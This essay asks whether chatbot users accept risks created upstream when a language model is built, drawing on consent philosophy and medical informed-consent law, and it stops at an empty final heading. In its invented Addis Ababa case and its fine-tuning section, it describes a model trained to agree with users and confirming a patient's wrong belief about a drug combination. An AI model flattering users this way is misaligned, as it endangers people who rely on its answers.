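# Which Risks from Building a Language Model Its Users Can Be Said to Accept

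## How a language model is built and where risk reaches the user

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It consists mostly of numbers, more than a trillion in the biggest models, which a training procedure adjusts until the program predicts the next piece of text well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people consult them about contracts, homework, symptoms and medicines. Some of the answers are wrong, and the person who relied on a wrong answer is usually the first to suffer for it. A court, or anyone else judging the matter, may then want to know whether that person had agreed to the risk.

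In older software, programmers wrote the rules, so an expert could look for the faulty line. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, why modern models differ. People still choose a model's general design, but its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, remain largely opaque to human understanding. People also decide which text to collect, how to split it up, what to reward in training, and what instructions to give the finished product. Users take no part in these decisions and rarely hear of them.

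### The parties

The *end user* is the person who types the request and relies on the answer. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *deployer* is the organisation that offers the model to end users, and may also be the developer. OpenAI is both, since it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, whereas a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model is only a deployer. Ramakrishnan calls firms like the shop "operators" and distinguishes them from users. The distinction matters because the software trade often calls business customers "users" too. A firm that builds on a model can test it, add instructions to it and often train it further before offering it to end users, who get only a text box.

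Several organisations may be behind that box. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarises visits to the doctor. One company trains the underlying model, and the app's maker adapts it using data from two unrelated hospitals. A patient who reads the summary depends on all four organisations but may know the name of only one.

### The five stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists six stages of development, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that they overlap and that different developers sometimes carry them out. A slightly different division works better for judging users' risks: data collection, tokenization, pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment. Tokenization, the cutting of text into units, is not one of the report's six stages, but it is separate here because it burdens speakers of some languages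 far more than others. Deployment includes integration, release and later updates, because the end user meets them as one product.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes training in stages, each starting from the checkpoint, or saved weights, of the one before. A flaw introduced early can therefore remain in the finished model, although later training may weaken it.

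In data collection, the developer gathers text, mostly from the web, and filters it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that remove menus, duplicates and hate speech, but sometimes also remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. The developer decides what to include, within the limits of what its data suppliers offer. Users can read about the data in broad categories. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web content, material from partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* repeats these categories and adds that the datasets contain trillions of tokens. Nobody can tell from these descriptions whether the data included a particular page about a drug.

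A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, using a fixed vocabulary that the developer derives from sample text. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a script that was rare in the sample may break into many, down to individual bytes. The developer fixes the vocabulary before training, and Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, points out that a business deploying the model cannot reduce the extra tokens without changing to another model. Businesses that pay by the token see the effect on their bills, while the end user sees ordinary words and at most notices that the answers arrive slowly.

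During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the collected text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after every error. In Ramakrishnan's example, the model receives the first words of a sentence about a cat on a mat, and the procedure checks its guess against the actual last word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a developer is reluctant to repeat it to correct a mistake. The developer chooses the model's design and size and the mixture of data; *K2-Horizon*, for instance, reports using about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (software-generated) text. The user sees fluent prose, which can be just as fluent when the fact behind it is rare in the training text.

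The pretrained model can only continue a text. Fine-tuning trains it to answer questions. People, or other models, write sample answers and rate the model's attempts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first is trained further to produce answers that score well. The developer decides what the raters should reward, and a deployer can often add its own round of fine-tuning. Users notice the result in the model's manner, which may be polite, cautious or quick to agree, but they do not see the guidelines that the raters followed.

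At deployment, the developer or deployer adds an interface, filters, often web search, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Every organisation in the chain can add its own prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) warns that deployers and users will often be unaware of what the others added. Changes continue after release. The developers of most leading models keep the weights to themselves and give access only through a website or a programming interface, which, as Ramakrishnan explains, leaves them in continuing control. They can use that control to repair faults, but they can also introduce them. Users see the product's name, screen and terms of use, and may never learn that something behind them has changed.

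An *upstream choice* is a decision made at any of these stages before the user's request, which the user neither makes nor sees. Users do control a few upstream settings. For example, they can refuse to let ChatGPT train further on their conversations, as OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. But that setting affects later training, not the model they are currently using.

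Users do not see some parts of how a model is built because companies keep them secret. Van Duijn and colleagues note that companies seldom publish every element of their training because they want to keep a competitive edge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several suppliers' work interacts, so they stay hidden until someone uses the system. Disclosure can therefore solve only part of the problem, since developers cannot disclose risks they do not know about. Even when every part of the training is open, as with models such as OLMo, an end user without technical skills learns little from it.

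*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* deals with organisations that regulators hold answerable for the AI they use. These organisations have supplier contracts and staff who can question the suppliers, but they still see little of the supply chain beyond the companies they contract with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues (2023). An end user normally has an agreement only with the deployer, and has no staff to question suppliers.

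### Bearing a risk and accepting it

A risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur, in the plainest of the senses that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes. A person *bears* a risk if the loss will be hers if the event occurs, whether or not she agreed to it. She *accepts* the risk if she agrees to bear it in a way that ought to count. Roughly, this means that she knew of the risk, understood it, was free to refuse, did something that amounts to agreeing, and suffered a harm of the kind she had agreed to.

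The encyclopedia separates risks people take voluntarily from risks others impose on them, and divides the imposed risks by whether the exposed person accepts them. Using a chatbot can involve both voluntary and imposed risks. Someone who asks one a medical question takes a risk voluntarily, and most people have by now heard that chatbots make mistakes. That is a serious reason to leave the loss with users. But she chose only to ask the question, while other people let a false page into the training data or trained the model to agree with her. It is an open question how far a general awareness that chatbots make mistakes counts as accepting risks from particular causes she has never heard of. The answer may well differ from one stage of building the model to another.

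Exposing someone to a risk she has not accepted does not always wrong her. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, and if driving required every resident's actual consent, any one of them could stop all traffic. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the encyclopedia suggests a solution based on reciprocity, in which exposure can be acceptable as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A developer could argue similarly for chatbots, since the people who bear the risk also get the help. That argument would need evidence that the exchange is fair, and even then it would not show that users had accepted the risk.

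### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman in Addis Ababa spends most of a day writing to a chatbot in Amharic about her health. Early on, she mentions that an antibiotic once made her face swell. Much later, she names two medicines, says she supposes they can be combined, and asks whether she can take both. The chatbot replies, without any caveat, that she can safely take them together. The answer is wrong, and she falls ill.

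Five different histories could lie behind that reply.

- In data collection, a health blog that wrongly declared the two medicines compatible slipped through the filters.
- Because of tokenization, her Amharic filled the context window (the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once) sooner than English would have, and her message about the allergy had already dropped out.
- Pretraining offered very little text about this pair of medicines, and the model produced a plausible guess.
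- Fine-tuning rewarded agreement with the user, and her remark that she supposed the medicines went together drew a yes.
- After release, an update removed an instruction under which the chatbot would have sent her to a pharmacist.

Somide's figures show that the allergy could drop out of the history. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, Amharic takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only about 14,300 Amharic ones. That is still a long conversation, so a short exchange would reach the limit only if the deployer kept less of the history to save money.

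The woman sees the same sentence on her screen in all five histories. Asking again would not help her much, because OpenAI warns that the same question may yield different answers, and a contradictory second reply would not make the cause any clearer. Experts also have trouble identifying the cause. Hopkins and colleagues compare the components of an AI system to a blended soup: different combinations of data and training can produce the same behaviour, so the finished model does not show which combination produced it. Causes can also interact. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of false answers and their origins, gives the example of incomplete training data combined with an unstable method of picking words when the model is used. Some origins are easier to trace. A deployer that keeps good logs could probably establish, as the woman could not, whether the message about the allergy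 was still in the window and when the last update went out.

### The order of the judgement

Deciding whether she accepted the risk that hurt her takes five steps, and their order matters. The first is to decide what acceptance requires, because anyone who reads the terms of use before doing so will be tempted to let the terms set the standard they have to meet. The second is to read what she actually agreed to when she began using the chatbot. Each stage of building the model then needs its own test, because agreeing to one risk need not mean agreeing to another. Suppose a line under the text box warned her that answers may contain errors. She has perhaps accepted some bad guesses about rare facts, but it is much less clear that she accepted having less usable conversation history in Amharic, which the warning didn't hint at.

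If acceptance fails at some stage, the fourth step is to ask whether disclosure would fix it. A deployer could tell Amharic speakers how much of a conversation fits in the model's context window, but it could not list the facts the model will get wrong, because nobody has such a list. It makes sense to decide who bears the loss only after this step, and acceptance alone will not settle that. The law may leave a loss with someone who never accepted the risk, for instance if nobody else was at fault, and it may make a company pay even though the user ticked the box.

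## What counts as accepting a risk

The oldest careful arguments about acceptance concern government. Philosophers who held that only agreement can bind a free person had to explain how citizens had agreed to laws that most of them never explicitly accepted. Anyone who claims that chatbot users have accepted the risks of how a model was built faces much the same problem. Hardly any user has ever said that she accepts the risk of harm from a badly filtered dataset, so if she has accepted it, she must have done so through something else she did.

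Accepting a risk could consist in giving *express* consent, through a statement, a signature or a click that stands for one. *Tacit* consent is agreement expressed without words, by silence or other conduct. *Hypothetical* consent is the agreement that a user, or a reasonable person in her place, would have given if asked. It differs in kind from the other two because nobody has done anything.

### Agreement without words

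According to Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, anyone who owns or uses any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by lodging there for a week or merely travelling on the highway. Locke distinguished this from express consent, an open declaration that makes someone a permanent member of the society. The traveller's obligation lasts only while he uses the road. A deployer relies on a similar idea when it counts using the service as agreeing to its terms.

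Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that staying in a country can imply consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and who does not freely consent to the master's authority by staying on board, since he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. Hume did allow one fairly good case of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws. Most chatbot users also came of their own accord, but unlike the foreigner, they know little about what they have entered. An employee who must use a chatbot to keep her job is closer to the man on the ship.

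None of this shows that silence never counts. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, as surely as if they had shouted "aye", because five conditions hold:

- They are awake, and know that the situation calls for their consent.
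- They have a reasonable time in which to object, and know how to do it.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not cost them dearly.

A member's silence would not count as consent if he could object only by turning a perfect back handspring or cutting off an arm. But a member who kept quiet because of a small deterrent, such as nerves or the fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented. Likewise, if refusing a chatbot would only have been inconvenient for a user, that inconvenience alone does not show that she did not consent. If she did not, the reason is more likely to be at the start of the list, since nobody asked her about the training data and she did not know there was anything to object to.

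Simmons thinks Locke confused giving a sign of consent with doing something that merely "implies" it. A person's conduct may suggest that she would have agreed if asked, or that she would be foolish not to. It may even put her under the same obligation as agreement would. Someone who joins a baseball game, for example, has to abide by the umpire's decisions, but that obligation comes from taking part in the scheme and its benefits, not from consent. A developer could make a similar argument about users who enjoy a cheap and helpful service. It might be a good argument, but it would rest on fairness rather than consent.

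Some philosophers find Simmons too strict in requiring that people intend to consent. An unsigned online summary, *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, gives the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor usually goes in to enjoy himself, not to take on an obligation. Under Raz's definition, he can still consent if he believes that entering will change what others may or must do, and that onlookers will understand it that way. Because this definition still requires knowledge, a visitor who never saw the notice has not consented.

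Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. Applied to chatbots, this would require the user to show that she had not agreed, which she could often do by pointing out that no one had mentioned the risk. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, goes further and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition may suit the legitimacy of governments, since people generally know that they have a government, but it suits upstream choices badly, because a user cannot dissent from a choice she doesn't know about, such as the choice of tokenizer.

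### Agreement that nobody gave

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) allows people to act in emergencies on the consent someone would have given if asked. If a truck is bearing down on a man whose back is turned, a bystander may push him violently out of the way, because there is overwhelming evidence that he would consent, no time to ask him, and a serious harm to avert. A deployer has time to ask, so this example does not support defending a developer on the grounds that users would have agreed. Feinberg also holds that what a reasonable person would have agreed to is no substitute for the choice of a competent adult, who may be less prudent than that imaginary person, or simply different.

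The argument is stronger if the woman in Addis Ababa would have used the chatbot even knowing everything about it. Feinberg, following Aristotle, distinguishes choosing *in* ignorance, where knowledge would have changed nothing, from choosing *by reason of* ignorance. If her ignorance made no difference, it seems odd to base a complaint on it. But how she would have used the chatbot matters too, not only whether she would have used it. If she had been told that it lost track of long conversations sooner in Amharic than in English, she would quite possibly have kept using it but mentioned her allergy again before asking about the medicines, and that could have been enough to keep her well.

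### Consent to a risk

Someone can consent to a risk without wanting the harm or being resigned to it. A man in a grudge fight agrees to the risk of a punch, though he does his best to avoid it. Feinberg discusses such cases under the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person is not wronged by what she consents to. The maxim also underlies the legal defence of assumption of risk. It favours developers more than their critics sometimes admit. Losing a bet is not theft, even if the gambler bet only because he expected to win. If every bad outcome cancelled the consent that preceded it, nobody could accept a risk, so the harm a chatbot's answer caused someone does not show whether she had accepted the danger.

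The maxim applies only to consent that is voluntary enough. For Feinberg, a risky choice is less voluntary to the extent that the person does not know of the risk, does not understand how it arises, or grasps its seriousness only intellectually. The degree of voluntariness required rises with the gravity of the harm, its probability, and the difficulty of undoing it. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast believing it is strawberry, a bystander should at most mention the mistake, but if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the bystander must stop him and find out whether he knows what he is doing. A user may therefore have accepted the risk of a wrong answer about a film's running time but not about a drug interaction, even though the chatbot, screen and warning were the same.

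Consent also has limits. A host who invites a guest to dinner accepts the risk that the guest will spill coffee on the rug or pass on a cold, but not that he will fly into a rage and smash the crockery. Feinberg uses this distinction to argue against an American decision, *United States v. Arthur Baldwin*. An undercover police agent took a job with Baldwin, lived in his house for six months and found cocaine there. The courts held that anyone who confides in others assumes the risk of betrayal. Feinberg answers that Baldwin had assumed the ordinary risk of a disloyal friend, but not the risk of an elaborate deception by the state.

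The dispute is about how specifically to describe the risk. If the risk is "a wrong answer", the woman in Addis Ababa seems to have accepted it, much as people accept that coffee may spill. She accepted it less clearly if the risk is "a wrong answer from a model that its developer had trained to agree with people". Both descriptions are true, but the more specific one matters when the cause made the harm much more likely than the user had reason to expect, or when someone could easily have avoided it.

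Informed consent is permission from someone who has learned of the material risks and alternatives, understands them and is free to refuse. It was developed in medicine for individual patients, and Hansson, the philosopher behind the reciprocity argument, thinks it fails when a project such as a new road exposes a whole group to risk. He argues that nobody can say exactly who belongs to the group and that giving every member a veto is unrealistic. His main objection is that people can only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped shape it.

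He grants that informed consent may still apply between a company and its individual customers, and an end user is usually a customer. But a tokenizer's vocabulary is more like the road, because it is the same for every user. An Amharic speaker who dislikes it can only reject the whole product. Her consent could settle whether she takes the model as it is, but not whether the developer was fair to Amharic speakers when it chose the vocabulary.

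### Having had a choice

Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, concludes that having a choice, under suitable conditions, matters more than making one. He starts from a person in a hurry who clicks "Agree" on terms he has not read and later wonders whether he has signed away half his income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks it is too quick to answer that the person cannot have given up what he never meant to give up. Suppose a gym that is closing notifies its members that it will give away anything left in their lockers after April 1, and one member means to fetch his tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to part with it, yet he has no complaint, because he had a good opportunity to keep it.

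By the same reasoning, a man who signs a climbing gym's waiver while too distracted to take it in can still accept the risks it describes, if he should reasonably have understood what he was signing. The hurried computer user has not agreed to give Bill Gates half his income, because nobody should reasonably have understood a software update to involve that.

Scanlon's account is the best philosophical support for leaving risk with users who ignored a clear warning, but it sets a demanding condition. He thinks people have reason to want a warning because it makes a bad result less likely. But a warning is enough only if it gives them as much protection and help as they could reasonably ask for, given the conditions in which they had to choose and the alternatives they had. The burden that protection would place on other people also counts, so a gym, for example, need not store old shoes forever.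 Where the stakes are very high, he accepts that perhaps only explicit and conscious agreement protects people enough.

Philosophers disagree about how to judge whether someone's opportunity was good. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve adapts Scanlon's example of a town that must remove hazardous material, where anyone outdoors that day risks lung damage. Officials can send everyone a plain warning, knowing it will make one curious resident go and look. Or they can pay for a more vivid warning that would keep her at home but would not reach one man, who will take his daily walk. Most people would rather protect the walker, because the curious woman could have stayed indoors.

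Scanlon explains this by the value of a warning to people in general. Voorhoeve objects that the officials know the plain warning will not help the curious woman. He would instead consider which outcomes she could reach and how well placed she was to reach the good ones, given how she is disposed to choose. On this view, a deployer whose own records showed that people act on confident medical answers despite a warning could not defend itself by pointing out that warnings usually help. It could still offer the partial defense that those people had been able to check the answers.

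### Accepting a risk one cannot describe

The woman learns only that errors occur from a line under the text box saying that the chatbot may make mistakes. She does not know their *kind*, which could be a misspelt name or a dangerous combination of medicines. She does not know their *likelihood*, which could be one answer in ten or one in a million, and could be higher in Amharic than in English. She also cannot judge their *severity*, which depends on what she asks and on whether anything will catch the error before she acts on it. If she knew these things even roughly, she could decide what to check at a pharmacy and what to take on trust. With only the warning, she has to guess or check everything, which would make the chatbot nearly useless.

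Still, every day people seem to accept risks they cannot describe. An airline passenger knows that aircraft occasionally crash but could not name one way a turbine fails. A patient takes a new drug whose rarest side effects will appear only after many thousands of people have taken it, and a diner eats food from a kitchen she will never see. We do not usually think any of them was tricked. Feinberg observes that moving to California exposes a person to earthquakes and city life to crime, while particular jobs, homes and marriages may carry special risks that do not appear in any actuarial table. If unforeseen risks voided consent, hardly any agreement would be valid. Refusing to let people make certain choices can also be disrespectful because, as Scanlon points out, it can mark them as less than competent. An adult who wants to try a new and imperfect tool may reasonably resent being told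 that she is unable to agree to it.

The usual reply is that other people help make these choices safe. Regulators certify aircraft and investigate crashes, drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, and inspectors visit kitchens. As a result, the passenger's vague belief that flying is very safe is also roughly true. She knows the kind of harm and its severity, and although she cannot describe the causes, institutions she has good reason to trust have kept the likelihood low. Liability also gives the airline a reason to be careful, and the passenger keeps her claim against a careless airline even though she chose to board. Even the climber in Scanlon's example waives only claims for injuries that the gym's negligence did not cause. So the everyday cases show people accepting the risk that remains after others have taken proper care, not agreeing to bear the loss whatever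 the company did.

In the hazardous-waste case, Scanlon treats giving people the choice as one safeguard among several, alongside fences and careful removal of the material. When the other safeguards are weak, the warning has to provide more of the protection.

People can accept a risk that no inspector has reduced. Mountaineers accept grave risks of this kind, and people ate at inns long before there were health inspectors. Inspection is a substitute for knowledge. A mountaineer can do without it because she has spent years learning what kills people on mountains, but a new chatbot user has no such experience. If nobody outside the company has checked the product for her purpose either, her belief that it is safe enough rests mostly on how its answers sound. If an independent body had tested a chatbot's answers about medicines and found them reliable, a user who knew no details of the tests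 could accept the remaining risk, much as a passenger accepts the risks of a journey.

One of Feinberg's examples suggests how someone can accept a risk that even experts cannot describe. A doctor tells a patient everything known about a drug's dangers, but not that its long-term effects on the kidneys have never been studied. The patient's acceptance is to that extent uninformed, and perhaps invalid. Had the doctor mentioned the gap, she could have accepted an unknown risk to her kidneys, because she would have known what had not been studied and what was at stake. Similarly, a deployer can tell users that nobody has tested a language model's answers about medicines in Amharic, even if it cannot predict any specific error. A general warning that the model may make mistakes does not identify what is unknown.

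### The five tests

These arguments yield five tests, and a user accepts a risk only if she passes all of them. The tests use the idea of a *material risk*, one that a reasonable person in the user's position would want to know about before deciding.

| Test | What it demands | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before she relies on the product, someone tells her of the material risks, including important matters that nobody has checked. | The company knew of the risk, or of the gap in its testing, and nothing it showed her mentioned either. |
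| Understanding | She grasps what kind of harm may follow, roughly how likely it is and how bad. | She could not have explained the risk beforehand, or skipped an easy precaution because she saw no need for it. |
| Freedom to refuse | She can turn the product down, or avoid the risky use of it, at a reasonable cost. | Refusing would have cost her a job, or left her without help she needed. |
| Authorisation | She does something that she knows will count as agreeing to bear the risk. | The company can point only to her use of the product, or to a click that she had no reason to connect with the risk. |
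| Scope | The harm is of the kind she agreed to risk, and comes about in a way the agreement covered. | The harm would have surprised her even if she had read and understood everything she agreed to. |

The disclosure test comes from Feinberg's requirement that nobody withhold information relevant to the risk. The kidney example extends that requirement to what nobody has studied. Understanding is a separate test because readers can misjudge a true statement that a company publishes. Hume's ship and Simmons's last two conditions support freedom to refuse. Authorisation follows from Feinberg's view that consent is an act, because other people cannot see into a person's mind and can rely only on what she has said or done. The dinner guest example supports the scope test.

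Defenders of weaker standards disagree about which tests to drop. A follower of Locke would count using the product as authorisation, whether or not the user understood what she was agreeing to. Raz's definition requires that understanding but does not require her to intend to bind herself. Scanlon would often accept a fair chance to understand in place of actual understanding, and could do without authorisation where the user had a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm. He has good reason to keep disclosure and freedom to refuse, because they make the opportunity good. An appeal to hypothetical consent requires neither disclosure nor authorisation. A company that treats "it may make mistakes" as covering every possible error in effect drops the scope test. This is the hardest omission to defend, because a click on unread terms could then cost someone half his income.

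The weaker standard is most persuasive when applied to understanding. A deployer cannot check what each user understands, and a user who scrolled past a clear, specific warning has a weak complaint against the company that wrote it. Still, it is more accurate to say that she had a fair chance to avoid the harm than that she accepted it. That chance may be a good reason to make her bear the loss, but it depends on how good the warning was and what else the company did to protect her, so a company that relies on it has to justify its own conduct as well as point to hers.

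## What informed consent requires in medicine

Medicine has the most developed rules for deciding when someone has accepted a risk she could not have discovered herself. Courts wrote the rules for doctors, and regulators wrote those for researchers. Both had to decide how much a patient must be told before she agrees, and how far her signature proves that she consented.

### Who decides what the patient should hear

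For a long time doctors largely decided what patients had to be told. Under the *professional standard*, a doctor had to mention the risks that other doctors customarily mentioned. One argument for this standard is that doctors know which dangers are medically serious and which warnings would only frighten a patient away from treatment she needs. The *reasonable-patient standard* instead requires the doctor to mention every material risk, whether or not other doctors customarily mention it.

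The classic American statement of that second standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old typist with back pain, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, Dr Spence, did not tell him that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence and the hospital, but the appeals court ordered a new trial.

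The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had any settled custom about what to tell patients, and feared that courts would mistake a habit of saying nothing for a custom. More fundamentally, it held that the patient is the one entitled to weigh the risk. A risk is therefore material when a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. The court did not require "full" disclosure, because that would be endless, and it excused doctors from mentioning dangers that people of average sophistication already know, such as infection.

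Users probably know by now that chatbots make errors, just as patients know that surgery can cause infection, and a deployer might argue that it therefore need not warn them. But people in 1959 also knew that operations can go wrong, and this did not excuse Spence from mentioning the specific risk of paralysis.

English and Scottish courts kept a version of the professional standard for longer. Under their version, the *Bolam* test, a doctor was not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted. The UK Supreme Court stopped applying this test to the disclosure of risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was diabetic, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk, because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean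 section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby suffered severe injuries at birth. Lower courts had focused on the small chance of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk of the shoulders getting stuck, which is itself an emergency, and discussed a caesarean.

The judgment adds a second part to the American test, under which a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would consider it significant. This part came from an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye had not been told that an operation could blind her in the other. The UK Supreme Court also held that doctors cannot judge whether a risk is material from percentages alone, and that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or by routinely collecting signatures.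 She also may not wait for the patient to ask about risks, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask. The woman in Addis Ababa, for example, could hardly have asked how much of her Amharic conversation the model could still take into account.

*Montgomery* also supports the argument for leaving risk with users. It treats patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain, take responsibility for the risks they run and live with the consequences. A patient may even decline to hear the risks, just as she may leave the leaflet in a medicine box unread, but in both cases she knows that information about the risks is available.

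Neither court would compensate a patient if disclosure would have made no difference. The court in *Canterbury* asked whether a prudent person, properly informed, would have declined the treatment, because hindsight is likely to colour an injured patient's testimony. The court in *Montgomery* considered what Mrs Montgomery herself would probably have done, and found the best evidence in the obstetrician's admission that Mrs Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean. Judges would have to adjust the *Canterbury* question to apply it to chatbots, because a warning may change how someone uses the product rather than whether she uses it, as with the woman's allergy.

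### What researchers must tell their subjects

Research has stricter rules, because the subject takes risks partly for other people's benefit. In the United States the main ones are in the Common Rule, a federal policy for research on human subjects that, according to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*, owes much to the Belmont Report on research ethics of 1979. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to tell each subject:

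- that the study is research, with its purpose, length and procedures, and which procedures are experimental;
- the reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts;
- the benefits that she or others may reasonably expect;
- any alternative procedures or treatments that might be better for her;
- how far her records will stay confidential;
- if the risk is more than minimal, whether she can get compensation or treatment for an injury;
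- whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
- that she is free to refuse or leave without losing anything she is otherwise entitled to;
- whether researchers may reuse her identifiable information or samples after removing the identifiers.

The explanation has to begin with the key facts relevant to the decision, in language the person consenting can understand. Where appropriate, it must also include two statements that bear directly on new technology. One is that the treatment may involve risks nobody can currently foresee, which is much the same admission Feinberg's doctor should have made about the untested effects on the kidneys. The other is a promise to tell her about significant new findings that may affect her willingness to continue.

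The rule also forbids any wording that releases, or appears to release, the researchers from liability for negligence. Like Scanlon's climber, a subject who signs still has a claim if the other party was careless.

A review board may, however, waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do the work otherwise, and the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. A developer could fairly cite this to show that even medical researchers do not need consent for every small risk. But it would be a weak precedent for a model's answers about medicines, and a board independent of the developer would normally have to approve the waiver.

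Researchers can store blood and tissue for decades, so they cannot tell a donor in advance which studies will use them. Medicine addresses this with *broad consent*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person can agree to the storage and later research use of her identifiable samples and data without hearing about each study. She must receive a description of the types of research that is specific enough for a reasonable person to expect the research that follows. She must also learn what researchers may share, with whom, and for how long, which may be indefinitely. Unless researchers will give her details of particular studies, they must tell her that they won't and that she might have refused some of them. If she refuses broad consent, a review board cannot waive the consent requirement.

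Broad consent is the closest medical equivalent to accepting the unknown risks of a language model, and it shows that consent need not list every future event. But it covers only the storage and reuse of donated material, where the main danger is to privacy, and does not let researchers try unspecified treatments on the donor. The donor is still told what kinds of use to expect and what information she will not receive.

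### What people understand after signing

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies, published up to October 2013, of what trial participants or their parents had understood. They left out studies that tested ways of improving consent. The pooled results were:

| What the participant understood or could do | Share of participants |
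|---|---|
| She could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Results varied so much between studies that these averages are only a rough guide; the 95% confidence interval for randomisation runs from 41.3% to 62.7%. Some participants may have forgotten what they once understood, since they were less able to name a risk the longer researchers waited to ask. But multiple-choice questions probably made some people look better informed than they were. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over thirty years, although they admit their analysis may have been too weak to detect one.

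*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a smaller review, included only studies that tested knowledge with a published questionnaire. In its 14 studies, comprehension of randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%, and in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali only 7% of participants understood the side effects. In an Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored at that level on a test. People may therefore be sincere when they say they have understood, and still be wrong. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska did not measure understanding in ordinary care, but they suspect it is no better than in trials, where participants probably get fuller explanations.

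Patients can still fail to understand a trial's risks after specialists have explained the trial to them. In Sweden, both a surgeon and an oncologist explained a prostate cancer trial to each man they invited. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, sent questionnaires to 100 of these men and received 80 replies. More than 80% of the men who replied understood randomisation, but only 12% answered correctly about the trial's additional risks. "Unsure" counted as a wrong answer. About half wanted more information and none wanted less.

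A patient can be told how a trial works and still misunderstand it. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* quotes a patient who had heard that a computer would allocate treatments at random, but concluded that it would study his symptoms and choose what suited him. Ethicists call mistaking research for ordinary care a *therapeutic misconception*. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes this from a *therapeutic misestimation*, in which the person knows she is in a trial but badly misjudges the chance of benefit or harm. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. Someone may think that the model looks up each answer in a checked database, or she may know that it generates text but greatly underestimate how often the text is false. A plain sentence could correct the first error, but correcting the second requires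 error rates for the kind of question she is asking.

A defender of chatbot companies can fairly ask why they should have to secure real understanding when two specialists in a Stockholm hospital could not. If acceptance always required it, many consents to clinical trials would also be invalid. The law avoids this by requiring only, in *Montgomery*, that reasonable care be taken to make the patient aware of the risks, not proof that she understood them. This standard is close to Scanlon's idea of a fair opportunity. But a trial participant who misses a risk can still rely, as an airline passenger does, on outside checks and on her right to sue for negligence.

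### Why consent never covers everything

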